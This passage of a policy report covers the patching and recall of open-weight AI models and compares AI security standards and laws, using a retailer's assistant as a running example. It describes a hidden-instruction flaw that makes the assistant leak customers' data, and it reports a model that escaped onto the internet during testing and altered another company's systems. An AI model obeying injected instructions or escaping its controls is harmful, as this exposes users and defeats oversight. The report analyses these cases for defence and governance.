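The developer first publishes an advisory that identifies the affected files by their hashes, describes the danger and suggests a temporary measure, such as keeping strangers' documents away from the assistant. The advisory leaves out the exact layout, because attackers also read advisories and the vulnerable copies are still running. The developer has no customer list, so the retailer hears about the flaw only if the employee responsible for the model sees the advisory.

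Six weeks later, the developer releases corrected weights. The retailer repeats its 600 hijacking attempts and its ordinary quality tests on them, then moves customers to the new version in stages.

The developer also notifies hosting platforms, preferably a few days before the advisory. Companies that run the model for other businesses are especially important to notify, because one of them can replace the model for thousands of customers at once. Download sites can put a warning on the old version and make the new one the default. Deleting the old file would prevent some new installations but make it harder for researchers to check whether the fix works.

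The model's 2,000 public descendants are harder to fix. If 1,400 of them name their parent, the site can easily contact their owners, but each owner has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on the corrected weights. If owners do this for half of the 1,400, 700 descendants are repaired and 1,300 still have the flaw. Those 1,300 include the 600 that don't name their parent, whose users may not know that the advisory applies to them.

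### Recalls and software patches

Releasing corrected weights is more like patching open-source software than recalling a product, because old copies stay in use until their owners replace them. With a furniture recall, if a retailer has sold 10,000 bookcases that can tip over and customers return 7,000, roughly 70% of the danger is gone, because nobody can copy the remaining 3,000.

| | Bookcase recall | Open-source patch | Corrected weights |
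|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching owners | The seller may have names and addresses | Scanners can often detect the affected version | Adopters have to watch for news |
| Checking the fix | Inspect the new bracket | Read the changed lines and test them | Test the behaviour, because the changed numbers explain little |
| Fixing modified versions | Rarely necessary | Other projects can often copy the changed lines | Owners usually have to repeat their fine-tuning |
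| Old copies | Returned ones are gone | Remain available | Remain available |

How much corrected weights help depends on whom the flaw endangers. The hidden-instruction flaw endangers the organisations that run the model, so they have a reason to switch to the corrected weights. If 7,000 of the 10,000 organisations switch, the danger falls by about 70%.

Suppose the researcher had instead discovered that the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The same 7,000 organisations might install a safer version, but they were never going to make a virus. Anyone who wanted to make one would keep the old file or get a copy from someone else, so the fix would remove almost none of the danger.

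Tse and colleagues accept that if a released model proves unacceptably dangerous, the wider ecosystem has to respond. Platforms can take down public copies, which slows the spread. Defenders also have to protect whatever the model could be used to attack. For a biological threat, companies that make DNA to order could screen every request for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer had used.

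## How the main standards and laws compare

Nearly all the main AI standards and laws call for monitoring, a plan for failures, checks on models from elsewhere and prompt repairs. They differ in whom they bind and whether anyone checks compliance. Hardly any sets a number of days for a repair or a threshold for an alert. Most of the firm deadlines are for incident reports, and the AI-specific ones mostly apply to companies that train the largest models.

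ETSI, a European standards body, publishes EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI. NIST is working on overlays that adapt the SP 800-53 controls to AI, and on a Cyber AI Profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. This table lists the provisions closest to each task.

| Framework | Model failure | Use of open-weight models | Fixing vulnerabilities | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
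| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Measure 2.6, Manage 2.4 | Manage 3.1 and 3.2 | Manage 1.2 | Measure 2.4, Manage 4.1 |
| NIST SP 800-53 | SI-17 | SR-4, SR-11 | SI-2, RA-5 | CA-7, SI-4 |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI (incomplete) | SI-17 | SR-4, SR-11 | RA-5 | CA-7, SI-4 |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Respond, Recover | Govern | Identify, Protect | Detect |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.8.4, clause 10.2 | A.10.3 | A.6.2.6 | A.6.2.6, clause 9.1 |
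| ETSI EN 304 223 | Principle 6 | Principle 7 | Principle 11 | Principle 12 |
| AICM | MDS-11 | MDS-12 | TVM-08 | MDS-10 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Articles 15 and 73 | Article 25 | Articles 15 and 20 | Article 72 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Article 55 | Article 53 | Article 55 | Article 55 and the code of practice |
| US state laws on frontier models | Incident reports | None | None | None |
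| US federal review | None | None | None | None |

The frameworks differ more in their force and in the evidence an organisation has to produce.

| Framework | Who acts | Binding? | Numbers | Evidence | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Anyone who builds or uses AI | No | None | The organisation's own records | A third-party resource like any other |
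| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and others by contract | On agencies | The organisation fills in blanks | Documents, interviews and tests | The same as other software |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | The same | Not yet | Some recommended values planned | The same | Will cover models run on the organisation's own machines |
| Cyber AI Profile | Any organisation | No | Priorities from 1 to 3 | None prescribed | Part of the supply chain |
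| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certified organisation | By choice or contract | None | Records that an outside auditor checks | No separate rule |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers, system operators, data custodians | By choice or contract | None | Logs, test results, written justifications | Extra duties for poorly documented models |
| AICM | Five roles | By choice or contract | Some intervals, but no repair deadline | A self-assessment or an audit | A separate control |
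| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the system's provider | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Reports within 2, 10 or 15 days | Technical documents, logs, a monitoring plan | No exemption |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model provider | Yes | A computing threshold; deadlines in the code | Documents, evaluations, incident reports | A partial exemption |
| US state laws on frontier models | Developers of the largest models | California's is in force | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | No exemption in California |
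| US federal review | Developers of "covered frontier models" | Officially voluntary | Up to 30 days of review | Unpublished | Left out |

### NIST's guidance and controls

The AI Risk Management Framework groups desired outcomes under four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation should show that its system can fail safely, particularly in situations it was not built for. Under Manage 2.4, specific people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Under Manage 3.2, the organisation should monitor pre-trained models as part of ordinary maintenance, whether it downloads them or uses a hosted service.

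NIST's 2024 generative AI profile applies the same framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions, including contingency plans for failures at a supplier. The profile sets no minimum that every organisation must reach, so the furniture retailer could use it for ideas but couldn't fail an audit against it.

SP 800-53 is much easier for an assessor to check. Its control on flaw remediation, SI-2, requires an organisation to test security updates for effectiveness and side effects, and to install them within a period the organisation chooses. The control's text has a blank for this period, whereas TVM-08 in the AICM has no such blank. Once the retailer fills in "14 days", an assessor can compare that number with the patch records.

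SI-17, the control on fail-safe procedures, similarly has the organisation list the failures it expects and what the system should do in each case. One of the retailer's entries might be "if the refund filter doesn't respond within two seconds, send the question to staff". This would settle in advance whether the assistant fails open or closed. NIST's three baselines, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, all include SI-2 and CA-7 but leave out SI-17, so agencies adopt SI-17 only if they decide they need it.

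CA-7, the control on continuous monitoring, requires an organisation to choose metrics, decide how often to measure them and report the results. These metrics concern security and whether the controls work, so CA-7 is not a counterpart to MDS-10, though it is easy to misread as one. The assistant could misstate one delivery date in ten even if every patch was current and every filter was running. To catch such errors, an agency has to add metrics for answer quality.

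An overlay tailors such controls to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in blanks. In a January outline, NIST (2026) proposed adapting SI-17, CA-7 and RA-5 (vulnerability scanning) to predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data. The outline's two examples are forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. For RA-5, NIST plans to recommend a value for at least one blank, which might give adopters a number to start from.

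The list is still incomplete and doesn't include SI-2 (flaw remediation). The outline assumes that organisations already apply the moderate baseline, which includes SI-2. But RA-5 (vulnerability monitoring and scanning) is also in that baseline and still gets special treatment. SI-2 needs special treatment at least as much, because repairing models takes so much testing.

NIST planned to issue drafts of the introductory and predictive AI volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed nothing newer than the outline. NIST had renamed the series from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of 29 September required federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", though the earlier documents keep the old name. The volume on generative AI,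 which the retailer would need for its assistant, comes after the one on predictive AI.

The Cyber AI Profile is also unfinished. National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026) describes the December 2025 draft, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. Standard cybersecurity practices apply under the draft where AI makes no difference, so a small security team can concentrate on the other outcomes. The draft also recommends including key suppliers in incident planning, but the developer of a free downloadable model might not respond to a request to take part.

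### ISO/IEC 42001 and ETSI EN 304 223

An outside auditor can certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001 after examining how it manages AI. The standard has 38 controls in an annex, and the company may leave some out if it records why. Under control A.6.2.6, the company has to define and document what it needs to keep a system running, including performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Under A.8.4 it needs a plan for telling users about incidents, and under clause 10.2 it has to deal with the causes when it fails to meet its own requirements.

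An auditor would therefore look for the retailer's monitoring procedure, its results, and a record of what staff did when refunds doubled. The retailer would still choose the alert threshold. Control A.10.3, on suppliers, is hard to apply to an open-weight model because the retailer can't make demands of a developer it has never dealt with. The retailer can apply the control only to its own decision to use the model.

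ETSI EN 304 223 suits that decision better. The standard has 13 principles and divides the duties between developers, system operators (here, the retailer) and data custodians. Under principle 7, a company that uses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. It also has to rerun evaluations on a released model before using it. The retailer's 600 hijacking attempts would be good evidence of both the risk assessment and the rerun evaluations.

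Principle 11 requires developers to provide security updates where possible, tell operators about them, and have a plan for cases where an update isn't possible. For a major update, developers should repeat their security tests as if they had made a new model. Principle 12 covers logging and monitoring, including monitoring for gradual changes in behaviour, which the wording of MDS-10 handles poorly. Neither principle sets a deadline in days, so the retailer would still need its own schedule.

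Although EN 304 223 is a European standard, following it doesn't automatically satisfy the EU AI Act. A standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the Act only after the Commission cites it for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. An assistant that answers questions about sofas isn't one of them. If the retailer built a system to rank its job applicants, though, it would be the provider of a high-risk system, and these articles would apply:

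- Article 15 requires a system to withstand errors and attacks. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, and requires measures against threats such as data poisoning where appropriate.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written plan.
- Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents to the authorities. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

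In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards weren't ready.

| Duty | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
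| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cooley also says the date for high-risk systems used by public authorities moved from 2026 to 2030. The original Act already set a date of 2 August 2030 for such systems if they were on the market before the rules took effect.

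Articles 72 and 73, which require providers to monitor high-risk systems and report incidents, aren't among the postponed provisions. But they probably don't cover any systems yet, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk are postponed. The European Union also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties of hiring-system providers begin.

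Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt from most of them unless their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major upgrades. A security patch probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but replacing the model might.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, fall on whoever places the model on the EU market. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their providers must test them under attack, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

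Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter promises a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, including breaches of fundamental rights. It also promises updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the end of the incident. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other means.

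Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of these models, run its own evaluations of the models, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. The Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to keep its records, and penalise it up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. The Office has to publish its decisions, including penalties, so adopters should eventually be able to learn what went wrong elsewhere. A national authority supervises the retailer's assistant because the retailer uses someone else's model.

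### Where the exemption for open models ends

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or fall under the transparency rules for chatbots and AI-made content. Using an open-source model doesn't make the retailer's own assistant open-source, so the retailer still has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI.

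A separate exemption covers general-purpose models. If a developer releases one under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and information on its use, the developer doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. The developer still needs the copyright policy and the summary of the model's training data.

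According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for the documentation exemption, even if its weights are published, when its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies above a certain size to get a separate licence. Some of the newer Chinese licences that the House committees described have terms like these, so their developers probably owe European adopters the full documentation. Few adopters are likely to know they could ask for it.

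The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of weights the model uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model that uses 32 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text takes 1.15 × 10²⁵, and the developer then has all the duties of Article 55, whatever the model's licence.

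The threshold is a poor measure of marginal risk, since an efficiently trained model could be dangerous below it. The code of practice comes closer to considering marginal risk, because a signatory doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if someone has already published the weights of a more capable model. This is sensible for theft, because a thief would gain little, but as with other marginal comparisons, the standard loosens with each release of a more capable model.

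A company that modifies a model can also become its provider. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the retailer fine-tuned a model on 5,000 questions and answers of 500 tokens each, it would use 2.5 million tokens, about one six-millionth of the 15 trillion used in the original training. That would put the retailer far below the limit, but the owner of a dangerous fine-tuned copy would also be far below it.

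The omnibus added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or images of child abuse. The ban also covers open systems. If a system wasn't meant for this purpose, its provider must take reasonable precautions and correct reported misuse. In an explanatory recital, the European Union accepts that what is reasonable depends on how the provider distributes the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. A developer that can't change copies it has already released may therefore have to do less than a website operator that can change its filters quickly.

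### American state laws and the federal review

California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to law enforcement or another public safety agency within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and, according to the accounting firm KPMG, includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, the occurrence of a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. The part about unauthorised access hardly applies to open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

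New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists 72 hours for New York and 15 days for California. In New York, a reasonable belief that an incident has happened is enough to start the 72 hours. Before the latest amendments to the RAISE Act, the chart listed maximum penalties of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The amendments became law by the end of March, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

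Legal summaries give different start dates for the New York duties. *New York’s RAISE Act Signals a Push Toward State-Level AI Safety Standards* gives 1 January 2027, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027. The law won't cover the retailer, because it applies to developers, not to businesses that use their models. Illinois has a similar act, which its emergency management agency administers.

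These laws could change quickly. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and New York's regulator will be able to accept federal rules in place of its own reporting rules, according to the law firm Davis Polk. There is not yet a general federal duty to report AI incidents that could replace the state rules. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about serious incidents reported to it, according to Tech Policy Press.

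The federal government reviews some models before release through a voluntary process created by President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the reviews last up to 30 days and focus on advanced hacking ability and other threats to national security. The order also prioritises the cyber defence of government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

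Outsiders can't tell exactly which models the review covers. The White House finished the rules in August but hadn't published them by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticises the administration, Conner argues that the process is voluntary only in name (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Ten days after the order, the government imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to selected partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a wide launch on 8 July. That is good evidence of pressure, though we don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

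The White House plan to vet AI models exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models from US companies, while MacCarthy believes it includes Chinese ones too. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies, which campaigned against restrictions on open models.

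The exemption can produce odd results. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. By MacCarthy's account, the government's concern about the closed version would apply equally to the open one, but only the closed version would be eligible for review. This seems backwards, because Meta could later withdraw the closed version but not the open one.

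### One data leak under all the rules

Suppose the retailer sells furniture in Germany and California. A supplier sends a document that triggers the hidden-instruction flaw in the open-weight model, and the assistant starts including other customers' names, addresses and orders in its replies. The retailer discovers the leak, which affects 3,000 people, at 10 a.m. on Monday 2 November 2026 and tells the model's developer on Wednesday 4 November.

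| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Retailer | Notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk | Thursday 5 November, 10 a.m. |
| GDPR | Retailer | Tell the affected customers, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| California's data breach law | Retailer | Tell customers, if the leak includes certain sensitive data | 2 December |
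| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Nobody | Nothing, because the assistant isn't high-risk | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer, if the model has systemic risk | Report the leak to the AI Office, if it counts as a serious incident | Under the code, 9 or 19 November |
| State laws on frontier models | Nobody | Nothing, because nobody died or was injured and there was no catastrophe | None |
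| US federal review | Nobody | Nothing, because it concerns releases | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Retailer, if certified | Follow its plan for telling users, and correct the cause | The retailer's own |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Retailer, if a contract requires it | Report the incident internally, and fix the flaw | The periods it wrote into the blanks |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Both, if they follow it | Developer issues an update if possible; retailer follows its incident plan | None |
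| AICM | Retailer, if it has adopted the matrix | Respond to the incident, and rank and repair the flaw | The retailer's own |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Cyber AI Profile | Retailer, if it follows them | Tell those affected, recover, and involve key suppliers | None |

The strictest deadline comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 law with no special rules for language models. The retailer has 72 hours to report a breach, including nights and weekends, but can send an incomplete notification and add details later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours. California's law covers items such as social security numbers and passwords, so a leak of names, addresses and furniture orders probably wouldn't trigger it.

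The developer's duty is less certain. If the model is below the computing threshold and the Commission hasn't designated it as a systemic risk, the developer has nothing to report under the AI Act. If the model is above the threshold, somebody has to decide whether the leak was a serious cybersecurity breach, a breach of fundamental rights or neither. A developer that signed the code would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report a breach of fundamental rights, counting from when it learned that its model was involved. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour warning would apply if the flaw were in a commercial product such as the serving software, but it is less clear whether a file of weights counts as a product.

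None of these laws required the retailer to tell the developer. Businesses that use high-risk systems will have to inform the provider of a serious incident, but the assistant isn't high-risk. If the retailer hadn't told the developer, thousands of other organisations could have kept running the same flawed model. Even a report to the AI Office wouldn't automatically reach them.

Most reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, which in practice gives more time to companies that monitor badly. Under a three-day deadline, if a leak began on 2 October, a retailer that noticed it the same day would have until 5 October to notify the authority, while one that noticed it a month later would have until 5 November. The authority could penalise the slower company for poor security, but only if it investigated why the leak took so long to find.

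### What a mapping between frameworks proves

A mapping pairs the provisions of one framework with similar ones in another. It saves real work, because the retailer can use one set of patch records for the AICM, SP 800-53 and a customer's questionnaire. It can also reveal a subject that a company has overlooked. Bregkou reports how the AICM's 247 controls compare with five other frameworks:

| Other framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
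|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1 | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

"No gap" means that the other framework covers the same ground as an AICM control. The percentages therefore measure the share of AICM controls that each framework fully covers, and a company using the AICM does not necessarily meet 59% of ISO/IEC 42001 or 20% of the EU AI Act. For example, if 50 AICM controls fully matched duties in a law with 40 duties, the mapping would show 20% whether those matches were spread across all 40 duties or limited to five. If they were limited to five, a company could adopt every control and still have nothing in place for the other 35.

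The results also depend on how readily the mappers count general wording as covering a specific control. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework are both broad documents, yet only 2% of AICM controls have a full gap with ISO/IEC 42001, compared with 45% for NIST's framework. NIST leaves most infrastructure security controls to SP 800-53, but ISO also leaves many of them to ISO/IEC 27001, its general security standard, so inconsistent matching may explain part of the difference.

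The AIUC-1 figures need similar care, because 97 of its 104 full gaps are general security controls deliberately left to other standards. Without those 97, AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of the remaining 150 controls, or 47% instead of 28%. Bregkou therefore rates its alignment as high. That is defensible, but a customer who saw only the rating might not realise that a company with AIUC-1 certification needs separate evidence that its buildings and laptops are secure.

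Two provisions that cover exactly the same subject can still differ in legal force, deadlines and the evidence they require. TVM-08 and SI-2 both concern repairs, so a mapping could reasonably pair them, but only SI-2 requires the organisation to write down a deadline in days. MDS-12 in the AICM and Article 53 of the AI Act both concern open models, but MDS-12 is mainly about how an adopter assesses a model, while Article 53 is about what a developer must publish. The Cloud Security Alliance also mapped its own product, so a company preparing for an inspection under the AI Act should start from the Act and work back to its controls.

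### Certificates, guidance and law

The case for certifiable controls is that customers can't inspect every supplier themselves. If the retailer depends on 40 software companies, an outside auditor can examine each one once and share the result with all of that company's customers. The audit also gives staff a deadline for getting the procedures working. But a certificate covers only a particular part of a company at one time. The American retail chain Target passed a payment card security audit in September 2013, and about two months later attackers began stealing card numbers, eventually taking 40 million.

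Supporters of risk-based guidance also argue that it needs general wording because attacks change faster than standards. Few security standards mentioned prompt injection before 2023, but a company following general advice to look for new risks could still have tested for it. But the company decides how much risk to accept, even when other people bear it. A retailer, for example, has a commercial reason to prevent false refunds, but less reason to report a leak that nobody else has noticed.

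That is the best argument for law, and it applies even more strongly to the release of dangerous weights, because the people at risk have no contract with the developer and can't choose a safer supplier. But laws are slow, and they depend on the other two approaches. The EU had to delay its rules for hiring and credit systems by 16 months because companies had no finished standards to follow. A narrow legal definition can also exclude ordinary failures, as the state laws exclude the retailer's leak.

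Evidence that compliance reduces incidents comes mostly from general cybersecurity. The UK government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. This is probably partly because careful companies are more likely to get the certificate. For example, a certificate with no effect would appear to prevent 57% of incidents if careful companies had one incident per hundred firms each year, careless ones had five, and 80% of certified firms but only 20% of the others were careful. Certified firms would then have 1.8 incidents per hundred and the others 4.2. The 92% difference is large enough to suggest that the certificate has some real benefit, but the size of that benefit is unclear.

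Research on legal duties has found mixed results. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states before and after they required companies to disclose data breaches, and found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. In a 2014 study of American healthcare organisations, Kwon and Johnson found that security investments made in advance were associated with fewer failures, and that voluntary investments had more effect than those made under outside pressure. A company that buys protection to satisfy a regulator may pay less attention to whether it works.

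Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for AI frameworks. A researcher would need incident counts from both certified and uncertified companies, but most companies that adopt a framework have no duty to count their incidents.
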